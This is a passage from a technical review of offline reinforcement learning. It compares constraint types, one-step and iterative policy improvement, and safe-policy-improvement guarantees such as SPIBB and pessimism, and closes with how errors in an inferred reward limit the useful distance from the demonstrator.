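ReDS clearly helped in the four tasks with the most variation and made little difference or did slightly worse in the other three. It also beat CQL overall on ten Atari games with data from several players. The pick-and-place demonstrator succeeded only 4 percent of the time, so even 15.1 percent is a large relative gain. In the ant and robot-arm tests, the researchers used true performance to choose which training checkpoint to report. An offline user can't do that and should expect lower scores.

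### The case for constraining probabilities

Two earlier support-based methods, BEAR and EDAC, scored zero on all four new ant datasets. Support constraints depend entirely on the learned copy of the demonstrator, which is harder to learn accurately when actions have many dimensions. Han and colleagues tested two ways of estimating how likely the demonstrator was to take an action. On two of nine simulated robot datasets, one estimator overestimated the likelihood of randomly altered actions, and the resulting policies did noticeably worse.

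The cutoff also causes problems. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes rare actions, which protects the learner from a poor estimate of D's value but also rules out the best action. A lower cutoff lets the learner rely on D as freely as on A, even though there is only about one recording of D for every sixty of A. Under a probability constraint, the penalty for using an action instead rises gradually as the action becomes rarer.

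Uneven data may also be less of a problem in standard tests than in the maze. The variation in divergence was only 2 on the ant datasets in D4RL, a widely used offline benchmark. Singh and colleagues think this explains why probability constraints perform well on those datasets.

Even on D4RL, though, the quality of the implementation seems to matter more than the type of constraint. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by their total scores on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets. Supported Policy Optimization, the support-based method whose cutoff we used earlier, scored 1,140, compared with 1,013 for TD3+BC and 1,010 for CQL. BEAR, which is also support-based, came last with 582.

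Some algorithms avoid estimating the support by using only actions that appear in the recordings. This is safe but restrictive, because with continuous actions a state may have just one recorded action. Mao and colleagues instead allow any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, and increase that distance around recorded actions with a poor advantage. They prove that these neighborhoods approximate the true support if there are enough recordings for each state, but the number their proof requires grows quickly with the number of action dimensions. For a six-dimensional robot movement, halving the distance takes at least 64 times as many recordings.

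Their method scored 1,195 on the locomotion datasets. When they mixed expert data with random behavior, its lead over the other types of constraint generally grew as the expert share fell. But a neighborhood can include actions the demonstrator never took, so the policy's safety depends on similar actions having similar consequences.

### Letting the strength vary by state

*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the probability constraint but trains a neural network to set its strength separately for each state. The network strengthens the constraint where the learned policy gives the recorded actions too little probability and relaxes it where the policy already agrees with those actions. The threshold for "too little" loosens during training. On 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, this method raised the total score of TD3+BC from 1,001 to 1,117 and that of CQL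 from 1,030 to 1,139.

Part of that gain may come from a second change. Luo and colleagues apply the constraint only to recordings with high returns or to actions with a positive estimated advantage, so the policy stays close to a better demonstrator. In a separate comparison, keeping this selection but fixing the constraint's strength made performance worse, which suggests that varying the strength also contributes.

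Adjusting the strength during training can help even if it is the same in every state. In Han and colleagues' method, the strength typically rose early on, when value estimates were poor, and fell later. On NeoRL2, a benchmark based on problems such as industrial control and medical treatment, the method had a total score of 512, compared with 426 for the recorded data and 449 for TD3+BC.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies a state-dependent constraint to a robot that practices while a human operator steps in to correct it. The robot's action may differ from the operator's average action by an amount that grows with the standard deviation of the operator's actions in that state. The robot therefore follows the operator closely where the corrections are consistent and relies more on its own value estimates where they vary.

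Zhao and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with two types of robot arm. One task was to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, which the operators found difficult. After an hour, the robot succeeded every time, while the success rate of a robot trained only to imitate the corrections fell to 40 percent as poor corrections accumulated. In another task, closing a trash bin, a fixed imitation weight worked well at first, but performance later dropped. Removing imitation gave a similar final result about 13 minutes later, so in that task the operator mainly sped up learning.

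However, consistency is an unreliable sign of quality. An operator who always approaches an object from the wrong side gives very consistent corrections, and this method would keep the robot closest to those corrections.

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses estimated values instead. The robot gives more weight to an operator's correction when its estimated value is higher than that of the robot's current choice. The target for this weight is the logistic function of the difference between the two values. If values lie between 0 and 1, the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so even a bad correction keeps some influence. On three tasks with a real robot arm, the method learned faster and needed less human help than earlier approaches.

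In *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025) also account for uncertainty in the value estimates. They train several value estimators and, in one version, set the imitation weight to the probability that the demonstrated action is better than the policy's. If the demonstrated action's estimated value is 0.1 higher and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight is 0.76. With standard deviations of 0.02, it is almost 1. After the same amount of practice on a simulated block-stacking task, their method succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for an existing method.

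The robots in these three studies all learned online. If an offline learner with an inferred reward overestimates the value of a bad action, a value-based rule would loosen the constraint in the states where it matters most.

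## One improvement step or several

After choosing a constraint, we have to decide how many improvement steps to take under it. One-step improvement uses estimates of the demonstrator's action values, Q_D, to improve the policy once. An iterative method then estimates the new policy's values from the same recordings, improves the policy again, and repeats. Later rounds can yield gains that the first round misses, but they depend on value estimates for a policy that produced none of the recordings.

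### How one mistake hides another

In an example task with two states, going left in state 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the run, while going right gives no reward and leads to state 2. In state 2, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the demonstrator takes the better action only 10 percent of the time. In state 1 it goes each way half the time, so its average return is 0.30.

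Suppose that the value estimates are exact and there is no penalty for distance. Going right in state 1 has a Q_D of 0.1, because Q_D is calculated with the demonstrator acting from state 2 onward, and the demonstrator usually chooses badly there. One greedy step corrects the choice in state 2 but chooses left in state 1, since 0.5 is more than 0.1. The resulting policy earns 0.5 and never reaches state 2. If we evaluate this policy, going right is worth 1, so a second greedy step produces a policy that goes right and earns 1.

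By the performance difference lemma, the better route's full gain of 0.7 is the sum of an advantage of −0.2 for the first action and a later advantage of +0.9. One-step improvement treats each state separately, so it rejects the first action, whose advantage is negative. In a longer row of states that all offer the same early exit, with slight discounting, each round of improvement corrects one more state, working backward from the reward.

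Many standard tasks don't have this structure. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) computed exact values for 155 deterministic games and grid worlds. In 104 of them, one greedy step from a uniformly random policy produces an optimal policy. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports that when randomness is added to the environments, one step still approximately solves more than half of them, and two to five rounds of value updates solve many more.

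Both results assume accurate values and no constraint. They also start from random behavior, which can be more informative than a demonstrator with a systematic mistake. A random player in state 2 would take the good action half the time, so going right would be worth 0.5, the same as going left.

### One step against several on a 2021 benchmark

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the two approaches on D4RL, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. All versions used the same KL penalty and started from the same clone and estimate of Q_D. The one-step version trained its policy for 100,000 updates. The multi-step version split those updates into five rounds and re-estimated the values after each. The iterative version made two value updates for every policy update. For each version, the researchers tried six constraint strengths in the simulator and reported the best one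 over ten training runs.

| Recordings | Cloning | One step | Five steps | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 49.8 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 60.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random | 2.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

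One step did best on all three medium datasets, which were recorded from a partly trained agent. On the random datasets, several steps usually did better, though no version learned to move well.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reported scores of 98.5 on the medium Hopper data and 64.4 on the medium HalfCheetah data with an iterative method. The 2021 comparison shows that simple forms of iteration can lose most of the gain from the first step, but better implementations can avoid this.

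### Why further steps can make a policy worse

Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify two causes. One is distribution shift, which means that the further a policy moves from the demonstrator, the fewer recordings there are for estimating the reward it would receive. To measure this, they trained new value estimates on separate data for policies saved during training. The errors tended to be larger for policies with a greater KL divergence from the demonstrator.

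The other cause is repeated exploitation of the same errors. Let ε(s, a) be the error that the value estimator makes at each update for action a in state s, and suppose it is the same for every policy. The estimated value of a policy π is then

Q̂_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) + E_π[Σ_t γ^t · ε(s_t, a_t)].

The errors act as an extra reward, and the policy collects more of it with each round of optimization. The assumption that the errors stay fixed fits inferred rewards well, because a mistake in the inferred reward does not depend on which policy we evaluate.

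The two-state example shows this effect if we change it so that both actions in state 2 give a reward of 0, but the learner wrongly estimates that the rare one gives 1. After one greedy step, the policy chooses the rare action in state 2 but still goes left in state 1, so it gets 0.5. After a second step, it goes right in state 1 and gets 0. The learner's calculations are the same as before, so its value estimates don't show whether the second step improves the policy or makes it worse.

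In the benchmark runs, the learner's estimates became too high as training went on. Estimates trained from scratch on separate data did not have this upward bias, although their squared errors also grew. This suggests that reusing the same data causes harm beyond that caused by distribution shift.

In a small experiment by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, whether one step or several worked better depended on the recordings. They used a 15-by-15 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner and noisy, mostly negative rewards along two walls. When the demonstrator mixed optimal moves with random ones, a single step gave the best policy. When they replaced the optimal moves with the worst possible ones, several steps did much better than one. The worse demonstrator visited the noisy walls more often, so the learner had better estimates of the rewards there. It also reached the good corner less often,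 so Q_D contained less information about that reward for a single step to use.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect several improvement steps to work better than one when the dataset is large and covers many states and actions. They prefer one step when the demonstrator is already fairly good and its recordings cover few states and actions. In a test that mixed random and medium HalfCheetah recordings, one step outperformed several once a small share of the recordings were medium.

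With a weak constraint, the iterative policies often improved at first and then collapsed. All three versions scored about the same when the constraint was strong, because a policy that barely differs from the demonstrator has nearly the same action values as the demonstrator. One-step improvement could usually work with a weaker constraint than the others, which partly makes up for having only one round.

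### When no recording shows the whole route

One improvement step does badly when the learner must combine parts of poor routes into a good one. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, tested this on six mazes that a simulated ant has to cross. Cloning scored 100 in total, one-step improvement 125, CQL 304, and their own method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), 378. On the four larger mazes, one-step improvement never scored above 0.3 out of 100. On nine locomotion datasets, which contain many nearly optimal runs, it totaled 685 and IQL totaled 692.

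IQL can account for outcomes several steps ahead without evaluating unrecorded actions. It estimates each state's value from the actions recorded there, giving weight τ to actions better than the current estimate and 1 − τ to worse ones. At τ = 0.5, the estimate is the ordinary average, which is the demonstrator's value. As τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the value of the best recorded action. IQL passes these values back from state to state, then extracts a policy at the end with a single constrained step.

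In state 2 of the example, the estimated value is

0.1τ / (0.1τ + 0.9(1 − τ)).

At τ = 0.7, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for locomotion, the value is 0.21, so the learner would still go left in state 1. At 0.9, their setting for the mazes, the value is 0.50 and the two directions tie. Going right looks better only when τ is above 0.9. If the good action were rarer, τ would have to be even higher, and the learner would then also give more weight to any recorded action that it overrates.

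### Many rounds that amount to one

An algorithm can run for many rounds and still end up with the one-step policy. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a method similar to CQL. The method repeatedly updates a critic, which is a learned estimate of action values, under a penalty like CQL's. When this penalty has a weight of 1, the critic converges to

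Q̂(s, a) = Q_D(s, a) · π_D(a|s) / π(a|s).

The method evaluates the demonstrator at every update, even though it is meant to evaluate the new policy. The penalty multiplies each value by π_D/π, so when the next update averages those values over the new policy's actions, π cancels and leaves an average over the demonstrator's actions.

The policy in this method maximizes the expected logarithm of the critic's values. Taking the logarithm of the formula above turns that objective into

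E_π[log Q_D(s, a)] − KL(π ‖ π_D),

which is one-step improvement with log Q_D in place of Q_D and a constraint strength of 1. Its solution is proportional to π_D · Q_D. In the two-state example, if we replace the zero rewards with tiny positive ones, this policy goes left five times out of six and earns about 0.58. More rounds would not bring it any closer to 1.

The proof requires finitely many states and actions, positive rewards, exact updates, and a policy that takes only actions within the demonstrator's support. The critic must also use a cross-entropy loss, whereas CQL and most other methods use squared error. In grid worlds that met these conditions, the two methods produced almost identical policies, including in one case where both were suboptimal.

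Eysenbach and colleagues also ran standard CQL on 100 random grid worlds designed to mislead one-step improvement. In most of them, CQL and one-step improvement chose the same wrong actions far more often than expected by chance. The similarity was greatest at a moderate penalty. But CQL's large lead in the ant mazes shows that the practical versions can behave very differently. The number of rounds an algorithm runs is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead it looks.

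### Moving the anchor after each step

Some iterative methods measure distance from the demonstrator in every round, while others measure it from the previous round's policy, which is called re-centering. With re-centering, the policy can end up far from the demonstrator even if each step is small, because the steps can add up.

With a KL penalty and advantages that stay fixed, we can work out the total exactly. Each step multiplies the previous policy by exp(Adv_D/β) and rescales it, so after K steps

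π_K(a|s) ∝ π_D(a|s) · exp(K · Adv_D(s, a)/β).

Taking K re-centered steps with constraint strength β gives the same policy as taking a single step with strength β/K. In the four-action example, five re-centered steps at β = 1 produce the same policy as one step at β = 0.2, which earns 0.720. Each of the five steps moves the policy by less than 0.02 nats, but together they take it 0.36 nats from the demonstrator. Re-centering alone therefore gives the same set of policies as lowering β.

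Re-centering has a different effect if the learner re-estimates the values after each step. The table shows true returns in the two-state example with exact values and β = 0.2.

| Rounds | Demonstrator's values, re-centered | New values, anchored to demonstrator | New values, re-centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.899 | 0.776 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.899 | 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.899 | 0.997 |

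Repeating the step with old values makes the policy more likely to go left. Using new values corrects this even with a fixed anchor, but the return then stops at 0.899 because the penalty pulls the policy toward the demonstrator. Re-centering the anchor improves the return more slowly at first, because the second round is anchored to a policy that prefers left, but it eventually removes this limit. At β = 0.1, new values with a fixed anchor would reach 0.996, so lowering β has almost the same benefit here.

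Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With finitely many states and actions, exact values and a suitable β, re-centering converges to the best policy within the demonstrator's support. Over enough rounds, the KL penalty therefore limits which actions the policy may use, but not how often it uses them. The earlier upper bounds on improvement at a given distance from the demonstrator still hold, but β no longer controls that distance.

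With neural networks, the same procedure performed poorly. Hu and colleagues attribute this to imperfect updates that let the policy drift a little further outside the support in each round. They got good results by penalizing distance from both the previous policy and the recorded actions, usually with 50 to 70 percent of the weight on the previous policy. Adding this penalty to TD3+BC raised its total score from 1,013 to 1,193 on 15 locomotion datasets and from 164 to 416 on the ant mazes. They also adjusted the penalty weights to suit the data, so re-centering the penalty on the previous policy may not account for the whole gain.

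Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, examine re-centering more directly. They first prove that with squared distance, as in TD3+BC, two steps can reach a point that no single step of any size can. In their example, they minimize ½(x₁² + 2x₂²) starting from (1, 1), with a penalty of 1/(2h) times the squared distance moved in each step. One step ends at (1/(1 + h), 1/(1 + 2h)), while two steps with h = 1 end at (1/4, 1/9). A single step needs h = 3 to bring the first coordinate to 1/4, and the second coordinate is then 1/7. The KL result above differs because fixed advantages push in the same direction at every step, whereas here the slope changes as the point moves. The proposition is only about which points can be reached, so it does not imply that two steps give a better policy.

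Choi and colleagues trained a chain of four policies on each of nine D4RL locomotion datasets. The first policy stays close to the recorded actions, each later one stays close to its predecessor, and only the last is deployed. A total horizon T, split equally among the four policies, sets how far the chain may move, so a larger T means a weaker constraint. For T up to 1.5, the chain averaged 69.1 and TD3+BC averaged 66.6. For T above 1.5 and up to 10, the averages were 79.9 and 41.9, and for larger T they were 41.4 and 19.3. Choi and colleagues chose these ranges after seeing the results, and the middle range starts just above the value of T at which TD3+BC did best.

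A further experiment isolated the effect of re-centering by training chains in which the third and fourth policies were anchored to the first policy instead of their predecessors. Re-centering changed the average score by −0.73 points, with a 95 percent interval from −10.6 to 8.1. It raised the score by 24.9 points on one Hopper dataset and lowered it by 32.8 on one HalfCheetah dataset.

About three quarters of the 38-point lead in the middle range comes from a stronger constraint, which plain TD3+BC could also have used. The learner's value estimates use only the first policy in the chain, which is the same as TD3+BC with a constraint four times stronger. That policy alone averaged 70.4. The later policies added 9.1 points on average, with an interval that includes zero.

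When Choi and colleagues instead chose each method's best horizon on two types of robot and tested it on the third, the chain averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC averaged 74.8. The chain scored much higher on Hopper but clearly lower on HalfCheetah. For a user who can't tune the constraint in a simulator, the chain's main advantage is that it works with a constraint too weak for TD3+BC.

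## Guaranteeing that the new policy is no worse

In most of the benchmark comparisons so far, researchers could test policies in a simulator and keep the best settings. An engineer replacing a gas turbine's controller can't safely test policies this way, and may want some assurance before deployment that the new policy will do at least as well as the old one. Several methods offer such guarantees. We assume at first that the recordings contain correct rewards.

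### Predicted gain minus a penalty

Replacing the new policy's states with the demonstrator's in the performance difference lemma gives a predicted gain that a learner can estimate from recordings:

L(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[Adv_D(s, a)], with s from the demonstrator's visits and a from π.

The true gain may be smaller because the new policy drifts into other states. Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026), in *FERPO*, give a lower bound that allows for this. Without their entropy bonus, it is

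J(π) − J(π_D) ≥ L(π) − 4γ · ε_A/(1 − γ)² · TV²,

where ε_A is the largest advantage in absolute value and TV is the total variation distance between the two policies in the state where they differ most. The penalty contains the square of TV because the error comes from two changes multiplied together, one in the actions and one in the states that follow. The predicted gain shrinks only in proportion to the size of the step. If it is positive, a small enough step in the same direction is certain to improve the policy.

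Kakade and Langford used this idea in conservative policy iteration. As *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) explains, the new policy is a mixture of the old policy and a greedy one, and the guaranteed gain depends on the greedy policy's share α. Suppose γ = 0.95, no advantage exceeds 0.5, and the greedy policy has an average advantage of 0.1 in the demonstrator's states. Switching to it completely has a predicted gain of 0.1 × 20 = 2. For a mixture, the guaranteed gain is 2α − 760α², which peaks at 0.0013 when the mixture follows the greedy policy in one of every 760 decisions and falls to zero at α = 0.0026. Conservative policy iteration can repeat these small steps because it collects fresh data from the environment after each one, which an offline learner can't do.

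Keeping a policy close to the demonstrator limits how much its true reward can rise or fall, but the predicted gain can still be negative. In the first check, optimizing a frequency-based reward at β = 1 moved the policy only 0.10 nats from the demonstrator and lowered its true reward by 0.014. Optimizing the true reward to the same distance would have raised it by 0.08.

Practical algorithms also weaken the guarantee. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an online method, limits the average divergence over visited states instead of the largest. Sanokowski and colleagues point out that this does not ensure the bound, and *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* concludes that TRPO "cannot be considered safe". According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of conservative policy iteration yet keeps its guarantee at each step when the value function is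 approximated, for example by a neural network. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves local improvement for exact KL-constrained updates if the learner's distribution over possible environments stays fixed.

Trust regions also ignore how much data supports each change. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* that, offline, a trust region that stays centered on the demonstrator is too cautious, while one whose center moves ends up at the policy that looks best in the estimated environment.

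### Copying the demonstrator where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) bases the constraint on how often each state-action pair appears in the data. Its method, SPIBB, first estimates a model of the environment from that data. If a pair appears fewer than N times, the new policy copies the demonstrator's probability for that action. In each state, the policy gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least N times. SPIBB then re-estimates the values and repeats until the policy stops changing.

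Suppose we have 100 recordings of the four-action example, with A, B, C and D appearing 60, 30, 9 and 1 times. At N = 20, SPIBB keeps C at 9 percent and D at 1 percent and moves the other 90 percent to B, which earns 0.748. At N = 5, it also moves C's 9 percent to B and earns 0.802. At N = 50, only A has enough examples, so the policy is the same as the demonstrator's. With 10,000 recordings, D would appear about 100 times, and SPIBB with N = 20 would always play it. A KL penalty with a fixed β would not loosen as data accumulate.

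With |S| states, |A| actions and returns between −V_max and V_max, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true gain is at least

predicted gain − 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √((2/N) · log(2|S||A| · 2^|S|/δ)).

The predicted gain here is the new policy's advantage over the demonstrator in the estimated environment. To keep the penalty below a tolerance ζ, the threshold must be

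N = 32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2|S||A| · 2^|S|/δ).

For 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 1,280,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so N is about 32.8 million. An earlier bound for ordinary optimization has 8 in place of 32 and gives 8.2 million, but it requires every state-action pair to reach that count. SPIBB can keep the demonstrator's probabilities for rare pairs. If the demonstrator takes an action 1 percent of the time in some state, SPIBB would need about 3.3 billion visits to that state before changing the action's probability.

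### Thresholds of 5 to 20

Laroche and colleagues ran SPIBB with thresholds between 5 and 20. One test used a five-by-five grid with four moves and γ = 0.95, which matches the calculation above. Reaching the far corner earns 1, and each move goes in the intended direction 75 percent of the time. At N = 20 the theorem's penalty is 128, but no return in this task can exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The case for SPIBB at these thresholds therefore depends on the experiments.

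The demonstrator in the grid earned 0.4, and the best policy earned 0.6. The researchers generated datasets and trained policies 100,000 times, then reported the average result overall and for the worst 1 percent. A learner that simply optimized in the estimated environment beat the demonstrator on average, but its worst policies did very poorly even with large datasets. The demonstrator takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contains only one or two examples of them, and the learner sometimes chose such an action because of one lucky result. SPIBB came close to the optimum on large datasets. Its worst policies did at least as well as the demonstrator, except for slight losses at low thresholds when the dataset had only ten runs.

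One variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it. This variant did better still, although it has no guarantee. In the four-action example at N = 20, it would drop C and earn 0.802. It benefits because a reasonable demonstrator usually has a good reason to avoid an action. On data collected with random moves, the original method did slightly better.

In randomly generated tasks with 50 states, SPIBB's caution helped most when the demonstrator was already good, since the other methods then did much worse in their worst runs. With a poor demonstrator, ordinary optimization did better than SPIBB on small datasets, because almost any change was an improvement. A user with a weak demonstrator may therefore give up much of the available gain for unneeded protection.

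### Attempts to reduce the count

The factor 2^|S| in the theorem allows for an action leading to any combination of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes it by treating each move as a chain of choices between two outcomes. This changes only the proof, so users can run SPIBB as before. The count in our example falls from 32.8 million to 18.3 million, and the reduction grows with the number of states. The paper also derives a tighter bound, but even that requires more than 10 million examples per pair in an environment with 100 states, which Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues call infeasible.

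*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools examples from pairs that share the same unknown probabilities. On an icy grid, for instance, every square may have the same chance of a slip. In some tasks, pooling gave the same performance with about a hundredth of the data. But a wrong estimate then affects many states, and the worst runs sometimes fell further below the demonstrator than with ordinary SPIBB. At a threshold of 200, the guarantee still allowed a loss of about 2,895 in a taxi-routing task.

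A policy can be no worse than its demonstrator and still be dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this with a shield that filters the actions SPIBB may choose. The user specifies the unsafe states, the target states, and which transitions are possible. The method computes a range for each transition probability from the data, then finds each action's worst-case chance of reaching a target state before an unsafe one. It removes actions whose chance is too low. In most tests, the shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data.

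### Allowing small changes to rare actions

SPIBB treats an action with 19 examples very differently from one with 21. Nadjahi and colleagues replace the cutoff with a budget in each state:

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_D(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s, a) is an error estimate proportional to 1/√n for a pair with n examples. In the four-action example with 100 recordings, the same budget can move 3.6 times as much probability from A to B as from A to D.

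Nadjahi and colleagues proved a guarantee for this soft variant, assuming that uncertainty grows only slightly from one step to the next. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption often fails. If an action leads to one of n states with equal probability, each of those states has about 1/n as many recordings, so the error estimate grows by a factor of about √n. The assumption requires this factor to be below 1/γ, so two possible next states are enough to break it when γ is above 0.71.

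Scholl and colleagues prove a corrected guarantee with an extra condition. They average the returns that followed each action in the recordings, and the new policy must be at least as good as the demonstrator by these averages in every state. Its loss is then at most ε · G_max/(1 − γ) with high probability, where G_max is the largest possible return in absolute value. However, their best-performing SPIBB-style method omits this condition and counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget.

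### When the demonstrator's policy is unknown

SPIBB needs to know π_D, but with a human demonstrator a user usually has only the recordings. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use the observed action frequencies instead. This adds

2R_max/(1 − γ) · √((3|S||A| + 4 · log(1/δ′))/(2n))

to the tolerance and 2δ′ to the failure probability, where n is the number of recorded runs and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. In the 25-state example with R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, keeping this extra term below 0.1 takes about 25 million runs. The proof treats the estimated policy as if it had produced the recordings, which is plausible but not exact. In their experiments, using the estimate cost little performance compared with knowing the true policy.

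### Testing a finished policy on old recordings

High-confidence policy improvement instead estimates the new policy's return from the recorded runs and accepts the policy only if a lower confidence bound on that return is high enough. The estimate uses importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded return by the ratio of the run's probability under the new policy to its probability under the demonstrator. This requires no model of the environment and works with infinitely many states.

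The ratios multiply over a run. If a policy raises the probability of one of two actions from 30 percent to 90 percent at each decision, the average squared weight is 2.7 after one decision and about 470 million after twenty, so a few runs dominate the estimate. Simão and colleagues describe the available confidence bounds as too conservative, too optimistic, or dependent on a normal approximation that fails with few runs. The test is most useful for short tasks or for policies that differ from the demonstrator in only a few decisions.

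### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner gives each policy a lower confidence bound on its return, low(π), and picks the policy π̂ with the highest one. If the bounds hold, then for every candidate π

J(π̂) ≥ low(π̂) ≥ low(π) = J(π) − [J(π) − low(π)].

The term in brackets is the uncertainty about π. The chosen policy therefore does nearly as well as any candidate that the data cover well, even if the data cover the others poorly. The best of these well-covered candidates can be much better than the demonstrator. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) and Cheng and colleagues (2022) developed guarantees of this kind.

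In the four-action example, the learner could score each action by its average reward minus 0.5/√n, where n is the number of examples of that action. With 100 recordings, B scores 0.71 and D scores 0.50, so the learner plays B and earns a reward of 0.8. With 10,000 recordings, D scores 0.95 and the learner switches to D.

A learner can also be pessimistic about the difference between a policy's return and the demonstrator's. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) maximize the smallest gain over the demonstrator across all environments consistent with the data. As in Syed and Schapire's game, the solution can't be worse than the demonstrator, but here the guarantee requires the true environment to be among those considered. Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so it is impractical for large problems.

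Performance depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In the grid experiments by Laroche and colleagues, a method that subtracts κ/√n from each reward worked very well on average at κ = 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like a learner with no penalty, and at 0.004 it stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. The right value would be hard to find without a simulator.

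Scholl and colleagues found that penalizing values tended to give better average returns, while restricting the policy gave better worst cases, especially with little data. They also tested settings that had to give a meaningful guarantee. The task was to keep a boat close to a waterfall without going over, with 25 states and 5 actions. The demonstrator had a return of 29.5, and the best policy has a return of 43.1. The table shows the average return in the worst 1 percent of runs and the guaranteed minimum. The soft variant is the corrected one with a tighter error estimate, and DUIPI penalizes the estimated variance of action values.

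| Recorded steps | Soft variant, worst 1% | Soft variant, guaranteed | DUIPI, worst 1% | DUIPI, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Only DUIPI guaranteed a return above the demonstrator's, and it needed a very large dataset for such a small task. Its guarantee is also less rigorous, because it approximates the variance and assumes that errors in the values are normally distributed. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of this test because it would have needed roughly 2 million examples per state-action pair even for a tolerance of 8.

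### What the guarantees cover when the reward is inferred

If the learner uses an inferred reward, these guarantees cover improvement on that reward only. Suppose SPIBB uses the frequency-based reward log π_D in the four-action example, with 100 recordings and N = 20. It moves 90 percent of the probability to A instead of B. The average inferred reward rises from −0.93 to −0.72, while the average true reward falls from 0.568 to 0.478. More data would not fix this. With enough recordings, the policy would always play A and earn a true reward of 0.5, and SPIBB's theorem would correctly guarantee an improvement on the inferred reward.

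Inferring the reward from the same recordings can also invalidate a statistical guarantee. The corrected guarantee for the soft variant averages returns and assumes that the reward does not depend on them. A user can meet this assumption by inferring the reward from one part of the recordings and using the rest for the guarantee. SPIBB's bound on the transition probabilities doesn't need this split because it holds for all rewards at once.

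Some protection is possible even if the inferred reward is wrong. The shield's guarantee depends on the user's list of unsafe states and the possible transitions, so an error in the reward does not affect it. If the recordings include a trustworthy outcome, such as whether a patient recovered, an evaluator can apply the importance-sampling test to that outcome even though the learner optimized something else.

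## How errors in the inferred reward limit the useful distance

If the inferred reward contains errors, moving further from the demonstrator can raise the true reward for a while and then lower it. The useful distance is where the true reward peaks. That distance depends on how large the errors are, which actions they affect, and how quickly those actions become more common as the constraint weakens.

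### Separating the real gain from the error

Let e(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) be the error for an action, meaning its inferred reward minus its true reward. For any policy π,

true gain = inferred gain − (E_π[e] − E_D[e]).

An error that is the same for every action cancels out. The damage comes from moving toward actions that the learner overrates.

To limit that damage, subtract the demonstrator's average error ē from every error, which changes nothing because both policies' probabilities add up to 1. The change in error is then

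Σ_a π_D(a) · (π(a)/π_D(a) − 1) · (e(a) − ē).

This is the demonstrator's average of a product. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it cannot exceed the square root of the two factors' mean squares multiplied together. The mean square of π/π_D − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, χ²(π ‖ π_D) = Σ_a π(a)²/π_D(a) − 1, and the mean square of e − ē is the variance of the error. Therefore

change in error ≤ √(χ²(π ‖ π_D) · Var_D(e)).

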